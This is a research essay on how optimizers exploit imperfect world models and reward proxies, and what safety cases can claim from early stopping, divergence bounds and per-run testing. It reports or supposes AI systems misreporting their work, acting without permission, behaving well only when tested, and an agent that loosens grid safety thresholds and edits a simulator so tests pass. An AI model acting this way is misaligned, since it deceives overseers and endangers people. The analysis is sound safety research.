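The largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A perfect simulated score would therefore guarantee only that the real return is above −498, which is uninformative because returns can't be negative. Reducing the penalty to 10 would require both errors to be about one in 6,000. The bound is more informative over short horizons. At a discount of 0.9, the penalty is 5.8 and the largest possible return is 10.

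Even with no model error, the penalty at a discount of 0.99 would be 400, although a perfect simulator gives the right return for every policy. The penalty remains because the proof uses π_D as an intermediate step. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) objects to this kind of bound for that reason. With a nearly perfect model, a good algorithm should search among all policies, not just those near the one that collected the data.

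Limiting the policy shift also sets a strict divergence budget. Janner and colleagues measure KL in practice and convert it to a bound on the shift with Pinsker's inequality. Guaranteeing a shift of at most 0.01 this way requires a KL of at most 0.0002 nats in every state.

### Rollout length as a budget

The penalty is so large mainly because errors compound over the whole task. Janner and colleagues therefore replace a few long rollouts with many short ones, called branched rollouts. Each starts from a state recorded in the real environment and continues in the model for only k steps.

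Their first bound for this scheme was smallest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. It assumed the worst about how fast model error grows as the policy changes. When they measured this growth, they found that it was slower for models trained on more data. Their second bound therefore uses ε_m′, the model error in the situations that the new policy meets. After some algebra, its penalty is

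$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Longer rollouts shrink the first term, because less of the return depends on the old policy's behaviour, but they increase the second. The best rollout length k is roughly where γ^k equals ε_m′/ε_π. With a discount of 0.99 and a policy shift of 0.01, a model error of 0.001 gives a best length of about 230 steps and a penalty of 66. At a model error of 0.005, the best length is about 70 steps. At 0.01, the penalty is 200 for rollouts of zero or one step, and longer rollouts increase it.

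So the best rollout length depends on the optimizer. An optimizer that steers towards the model's errors has a higher ε_m′ at the same policy shift and needs shorter rollouts. A length calibrated on a weaker optimizer would be too long for it, and the team could discover this only by comparing the model's predictions with real trajectories from the new policy.

In practice, short rollouts worked well. Janner and colleagues trained policies with SAC (soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and kept retraining the world model on new real data. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 steps during training, but keeping k at 1 throughout retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and 500-step rollouts were too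 inaccurate for effective learning. The trained Hopper policy's simulated and real returns were highly correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. The retraining probably helped, so these results don't show how long a policy can safely train against a fixed simulator.

A short rollout also can't rule out an exploit that needs only one wrong prediction. SAC trains a second network to estimate the future reward from each state. If the model wrongly predicts that an action leads to a valuable state, the error enters these estimates even when k = 1.

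*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a limit on the horizon that doesn't mention policy shift at all. It first proves a negative result for environments with finitely many states and actions. Unless the simulator ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or one of the two makes no distinction between them, any sufficiently rich set of policies includes a pair that the simulator ranks the wrong way round. Such mistakes may be tiny, so the paper then allows a tolerance ε. Let δ be the largest total variation error of the model in any state and for any action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The safe horizon is

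$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

Here "horizon" means 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. With δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the longest safe horizon is 11 steps. Within that horizon, if a trained policy beats the starting policy by more than 1 in the simulator, it can't be more than 1 worse than the starting policy in reality, whichever optimizer produced it. The bound is tight, so any longer horizon is unsafe for at least one model with this error.

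δ is hard to determine because it is the model's worst error over all states and actions, while tests on recorded data measure average error in familiar situations. If the model is completely wrong about one action in one state, δ is 1 and the safe horizon drops to two steps. A safe horizon of 100 steps would need a δ of about 0.0001.

### More search, worse plans

The clearest recent case of overoptimization inside a world model comes from planning. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies released world models that predict the future as a list of visual features. The planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal image. The usual planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal image, samples 300 new ones similar to those, and repeats this for 30 iterations.

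The team executed CEM's plan after every iteration on 148 problems in which an agent must go through a door to reach a goal. Success peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost fell throughout. The plan after 30 iterations failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved.

Tian and colleagues also measured how well the predicted costs still guided the search. At iteration 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did, so by then CEM was selecting mostly for the model's errors.

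They traced many of these errors to the training data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images, so the model underestimated the effect of each action. After they fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the full 30 iterations gave 82% success. The peak at 11 iterations came largely from one fault in one dataset, and a team that repairs such a fault should discard the old budget.

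A budget counted in simulated trajectories is no better than one counted in iterations. Doubling the iterations to 60 used 18,000 trajectories per plan and gave 28% success. Keeping 30 iterations but tripling the candidates to 900 used 27,000 trajectories per plan and gave 45% success.

Other planners show the same divergence in weaker forms. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined a planner that improves actions by following the world model's gradients, in a maze task for a simulated four-legged robot. The real error, measured as the squared distance between the state the robot reached and its current goal, was 25.3 before any gradient steps, 23.0 after 10, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90, while the predicted error kept falling. The real error mostly stalled and got only slightly worse.

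*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) varied the number of planning updates at a single decision in a block-pushing task. With 4, 8 and 12 updates, the agent succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases. Both additional failures came from one scene, so the result is only an illustration. In both, though, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

A planner can also stay close to a trusted policy, much as a KL limit keeps a trained policy near its reference. *Back on Track* (2026) centres CEM's samples on the actions of an existing robot policy and reports that this reduces, but does not eliminate, exploitation of the world model.

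### Robot policies trained in simulation

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes policies trained in rebuilt versions of a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. The learned simulators were accurate on held-out recordings, but those recordings contained no falls. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in the learned simulators, but in all 80 in a physics simulator. Their simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of a working policy. The comparison covers finished policies, so it doesn't show whether stopping earlier would have helped.

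Training in a world model can also work well. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a video generator as the simulator for policies that control robot arms. They saw the expected failure, in which the simulated arm grasps an object and the real one misses it. To limit such errors, they started some rollouts near critical moments of the task, so that the model made fewer predictions before reaching them. They also updated the world model once with trajectories from the partly trained policy. On a real Franka robot arm, average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, with 30 trials per task.

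How much a policy gains from training depends heavily on the accuracy of the world model. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), training raised success on one group of tasks by 0.8% with the least accurate world model and by 33.4% with the most accurate.

Longer rollouts aren't always worse. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that they gave better robot policies within the range tested, possibly because more of them reached the end of the task and earned a reward to learn from. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and real returns when a short-horizon planner that replans at every step had to swing up a jointed pendulum.

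### The same simulator with a second optimizer

None of these studies took a stopping point or rollout length chosen for one optimizer and tested it on another. Tian and colleagues came closest by running two planners on the same world models. The second planner, MPPI (model predictive path integral control), also samples many action sequences, but averages them, giving more weight to those with a low predicted cost. The table shows the share of problems that a planner solved at some iteration but failed with its final plan.

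| World model and task | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, door task | 52% | 68% |
| JEPA-WM, door task | 14% | 32% |
| LeWM, moving a cube | 16% | 17% |
| LeWM, two rooms | 7% | 7% |

The choice of planner made a clear difference on the door task and almost none on the other two. These figures compare final plans with earlier ones, so they don't show whether MPPI's success peaks at the same iteration as CEM's.

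The team tested early stopping only for CEM. They chose the stopping iteration on about 50 separate problems and applied it to new ones. Success was 56% on the door task and 68% on the cube task, as good as the best iteration in hindsight. In the two rooms it was 77%, compared with 80% for the best iteration. A calibrated budget can therefore carry over to new problems when the planner and the world model stay the same.

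A penalty did carry over between planners. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer, from two consecutive predicted states, the total movement command that would connect them. They penalized plans whose actions didn't match that command. Without early stopping, and with the same penalty weight for both planners, success on JEPA-WM's door task rose from 71% to 75% for CEM and from 56% to 94% for MPPI.

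Liu and colleagues also compared their gradient planner with a method that plans without gradient steps, using the same fixed world model for both. For the second method, they trained a separate network to propose action sequences and used the world model to pick the best of 100. Its error was 20.2, lower than the gradient planner's at any step count they tested. Part of this advantage may come from the proposals themselves, because the gradient planner started from random actions. They also reused their own method's planning settings on independently trained world models, which tests whether the settings transfer to a different proxy but not to a different optimizer.

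Janner and colleagues found that one-step rollouts also did well when they used the model only to improve SAC's reward estimates. This was a different use of the predictions, but the underlying algorithm was still SAC.

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave three related methods the same step budget, 200 steps of reinforcement learning in fixed video world models. All three raised average success on a robot benchmark, from 48.7% for the starting policy to between 56.8% and 63.7%. But all three build on GRPO, and the team set the budget in advance instead of basing it on the step at which one method's performance peaked.

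## What can a safety argument claim from early stopping?

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, discuss how AI developers should adapt the practice from older safety-critical industries. Writing an argument out premise by premise makes its gaps easier to see. An argument that reuses a stopping budget would go like this:

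1. Optimizer A trained a policy up to 6 nats from the reference policy, and tests found that policy safe.
2. Optimizer B's policy is also within 6 nats of the same reference policy, on the same prompts and by the same estimator.
3. Therefore B's policy is safe.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because the argument also needs the premise that B finds no policy within the budget that is worse than A's. Wahi distinguishes the policies a budget allows from those a particular optimizer can reliably discover, and A's clean result concerns only the policies A discovered.

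Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that the reference policy produces some exploit once in a million outputs, and that any run that samples the exploit will learn it. A's run draws 100,000 samples and does not find the exploit. Even if the exploit exists, a run of that length would miss it about 90% of the time, so the team should lower its estimate only to 47.5%. If B draws 10 million samples, it will almost certainly find the exploit if there is one, so B's risk is also about 47.5%. A's run provides no evidence about exploits that A could never have found.

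B may still turn out fine, as AlignProp did with its own stopping point, but the team can't conclude this from A's run.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explicitly states its premises about training and identifies research problems that must be solved before its argument becomes compelling. In the sketch, the developer trains an agent to be honest through debate, "subject to exploration guarantees", meaning assurances that training searches the possible behaviours thoroughly enough. A safety argument based on early stopping needs the opposite assurance, that the search won't reach the harmful policies.

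### A bound around a trusted policy

With a worst-case bound, such as a limit on the density ratio, the team doesn't need to predict what B will find, but it must show that the reference policy is safe enough. Suppose the team wants harmful behaviour in at most one task out of 10,000. A ratio limit of 1,000 allows B's policy to cause harm up to 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, so the reference policy must cause harm in at most one task out of 10 million. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 3/n with 95% confidence, so the team needs 30 million trials without a failure. Testing B's policy directly for a rate of one in 10,000 would take only 30,000 such trials.

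The bound is therefore most useful when the reference policy already has a long, well-monitored record, because the team can reuse that record for every new optimizer. It also helps when tests of the new policy are unreliable. A policy that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass all 30,000 trials, but it couldn't exceed a density-ratio limit that the system enforces on every output.

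Such a limit also blocks much of what developers want from reinforcement learning. If a model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts and training raises this to one in two, the density ratio for solving it is 500,000. A limit loose enough to permit that improvement would also let an equally rare exploit reach 50%. The limit is therefore useful mainly for tasks that the reference policy already does fairly well.

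### Calibrating on the strongest optimizer

A team could instead calibrate on the strongest optimizer it has and stop well short of the measured peak. This makes the missing premise easier to satisfy, because the next optimizer can be somewhat stronger than the calibration optimizer, as long as the margin covers the difference.

Nobody has a general way to choose that margin. Halving a step budget covers an optimizer that is twice as fast, but not one whose speed advantage is as large as DRaFT's over DDPO. A margin wide enough for every optimizer, such as the cut from 5.9 nats to 0.0059 for the one-in-a-million exploit, is a worst-case bound that doesn't depend on the calibration run.

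Research on image classifiers offers a precedent for safety claims that rest on weak tests. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Most attacks use the classifier's gradient to find such a change. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, which made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them. The team broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partly by approximating the missing gradients or averaging over the randomness that some defences added.

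Croce and Hein (2020) then built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning, and ran it on more than 50 published models. All but one had lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Many of those papers had tested their defences with attacks that were too weak or badly tuned.

Defences with a proof held up against new attacks. In randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed, the system adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the classifier's answers. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, then no change to the image smaller than

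$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is about 1.16. (Sampling gives only an estimate of p, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.) The proof covers every change within the radius, whatever attack finds it. But the guarantee costs accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the method certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, while an ordinary network of the same type classifies about 76% of unaltered images correctly.

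A calibrated budget resembles the defences that failed, and a density-ratio limit resembles the certified radius. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker tries to cause errors, while an ordinary optimizer only tries to raise the proxy score and causes harm as a by-product. The policy with the highest proxy score within a budget need not be the most harmful one, so the history of broken defences probably overstates the danger from ordinary training. Training a policy to *lower* the gold reward within the budget, and measuring how far the reward falls, would be closer to a strong attack.

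It is also much easier to tell when an attack on a classifier has worked. A tiny change to a photograph of a cat leaves it a photograph of a cat, so any new label is an error. Training is supposed to change a policy, so someone has to judge whether each change is good.

The last difference favours developers, who choose the optimizer, whereas a classifier's defender can't choose the attacker's method. A developer could therefore claim in a safety case that a budget is safe for one named algorithm, model and set of hyperparameters, and then use only those. The claim would not cover the next model, which is usually where the developer would most like to reuse it.

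Calibrating on the strongest optimizer also means training the most capable available system past its peak. For a frontier model that could be the riskiest run, so developers have reason to start with smaller ones. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In the meantime, the company was using smaller-scale training and evaluations to study model behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Doing the smaller runs first is sensible, but as evidence about the large run they have the same gap as the argument from A to B, because a problem that appears only under stronger training won't appear in them.

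### Testing each run

The remaining way to fix the argument is to drop the transferred budget and test B's own policy, at checkpoints during training and again at the end. The argument then no longer depends on a premise about what A would have found. However, every run needs new measurements, some of them expensive. Predictions of when hacking will begin, or signals computed during the run, can help decide when to test, but they don't replace measuring the true objective.

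A good result for one model shouldn't count for the next, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra shows. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. A safety case that relied on the predecessor's results would have missed the regression.

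An evaluation designed for a weaker policy can miss a stronger policy's failures, even when it is run again on the stronger policy, because nobody thought to test for them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole task trajectories before restoring limited access.

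The most serious weakness of run-by-run testing is that the test is only a stand-in for the true objective, so a more capable policy may pass it without being safe. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them.

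Retraining until a policy passes raises the chance of a false pass. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe policy 5% of the time, a developer who makes up to ten independent attempts, all producing unsafe policies, has a 40% chance of getting a false pass. A safety case should therefore report how many policies the developer tested, including those that failed.

The interval between tests is also a small step budget, so an interval chosen for A may be too long for B. In the log-odds model, with ηΔ = 0.01, an exploit takes about 460 steps to grow from 1% to 50% of outputs, and tests every 100 steps would catch it while it is growing. An optimizer ten times as fast covers the same range in 46 steps, so all of that growth could happen between two tests.

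### Limiting capability instead of steps

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the more general question of what happens when a very capable agent maximizes a fixed, imperfect objective. In the model, the designer's true reward r\* and the proxy r̂ both depend only on outcomes, which is what "consequentialist" means in the title. A reward for imitating human actions would not qualify. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent learns exactly how the environment works, then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

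They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V†, which lies between two reference values. The higher one, the contemporary value V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. Their example is a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and does nothing useful but also nothing terrible. The lower one, the primordial value V̄, is the best expected true reward when a fully informed agent maximizes a reward function unrelated to the true one. They assume that V̄ is much lower than V₀ because a competent agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

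Their main theorem gives the amount of information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\mathrm{att}}}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here p_att is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent aiming for that outcome would reach it. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes the unrelated reward function, and Bern(x) is a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability x. The KL term grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p_att appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, and so must specify a long list of safe alternatives.

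For example, with V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A person's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, which is a lot but possible. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for a coding agent, with terabytes to specify one outcome and millions or billions of outcomes on the list. But their bound counts the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it in full. The requirement is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or any given outcome is very unlikely to be attainable, and nobody has measured either.

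The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that discovers one outcome is bad learns nothing about similar ones. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of outcomes but not between them, whereas real reward models generalize imperfectly both within and between groups. Both versions assume that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to whether it is good.

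Under these conditions, the danger comes from competence. In their example, a coding agent manages software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Random code changes would do little damage, since hardly any would get accepted. A very capable agent could reduce the outage count by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so the tests still pass.

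Their third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. It concerns a KL-penalized agent that starts from the best uninformed policies and shifts towards high proxy reward with strength λ. If those starting policies differ in true value, then for any limit on the proxy's information, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero beat V₀. For small λ, the change in true reward is about λ times the covariance between proxy and true value across the starting policies, so a slight positive correlation is enough for an initial improvement.

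The theorem shows that a useful λ exists, but it doesn't give the value of λ or show that a value suited to one proxy or environment suits another. It therefore supports limiting optimization in general, but not transferring a budget between settings.

Marklund and colleagues interpret early stopping and KL regularization as ways to limit how much the agent learns about its environment. On that view, a step count is only an indirect limit, because a more sample-efficient optimizer learns more in the same number of steps. A step count also doesn't account for what was learned before the run. Marklund and colleagues use an uninformed policy as their baseline, but a pretrained language model already has a great deal of knowledge about computers, people and evaluation, and stopping its reinforcement learning early doesn't remove that knowledge.

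Limiting what the agent can do is the more direct remedy, but it also limits the benefit. They suggest that updating the proxy during use, with feedback from people, might reduce risk without that loss. They leave open the most common case in practice, where a developer stops training early, freezes the policy and deploys it. Such a policy doesn't explicitly maximize anything, and the theorems don't establish whether it is safe.

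OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has since called for evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each threshold. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts held-out text or code, and lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives log-perplexities on OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

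A perplexity limit doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but perplexity is the wrong measure for choosing a stopping budget. Two reinforcement learning optimizers that start from the same pretrained model start with the same perplexity, even if one exploits a proxy much faster than the other. Pachocki himself lists a related weakness, that step-by-step reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that the metric may miss gains from later training and that different training data and tokenisers make comparisons between companies difficult.

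A capability test on the finished model avoids this problem. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers could argue in a safety case that the systems of that time lacked the capability to cause catastrophic harm. For much more capable systems, developers would have to argue that their safeguards work or that the model won't use its capabilities to cause catastrophe. OpenAI may already be unable to argue that its strongest models lack the capability, at least for cyberattacks. Help Net Security reports that on 7 August 2026 the company determined that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities.

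### What developers claim

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and presents its guidelines as a first version.

The guidelines rely on evidence and controls for each run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes measures to find flawed training environments, penalize reward hacking, isolate the model and monitor its actions. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedures for reviewing and pausing runs. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. Training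 pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, the developer must be ready to pause every affected run.

Neither account mentions a limit on steps, compute or divergence as a reason to consider a run safe. The stopping rules they describe respond to events, such as an unanswered alert, rather than to a count. Neither account mentions a rule that a new algorithm or a larger model alone triggers re-evaluation, although a requirement for documents before every frontier run would cover many such changes. These are only two news accounts, and OpenAI's internal safety cases may include either.

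OpenAI's broader framework also sets safeguard requirements by capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach "High" capability, and during development as well for those that reach "Critical". By August 2026 the company was rewriting that framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

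Such frameworks have used compute to schedule tests. Early versions of OpenAI's framework called for new evaluations each time effective training compute doubled, and early versions of Anthropic's did so each time it quadrupled. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued that the fourfold interval was potentially unsafe, because a model's risks could change within a threefold increase. Like any other fixed test interval, a compute interval allows larger capability gains between tests when the training method is more efficient.

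Some rules account for changes after the original evaluation. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise a model's safety report if later training changes its capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. OpenAI also reassesses at least every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. However, someone must notice a change in capability before it can trigger a revision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also applies mainly to models the company has already deployed externally, when it is too late to decide when to stop their original training.

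By November 2026 OpenAI had moved further towards evidence from individual runs. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then to public release. It also describes stronger requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Because alignment is less certain during training, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring at that stage. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo's access includes selected training checkpoints, so it can compare a model's behaviour at different points in the same run.
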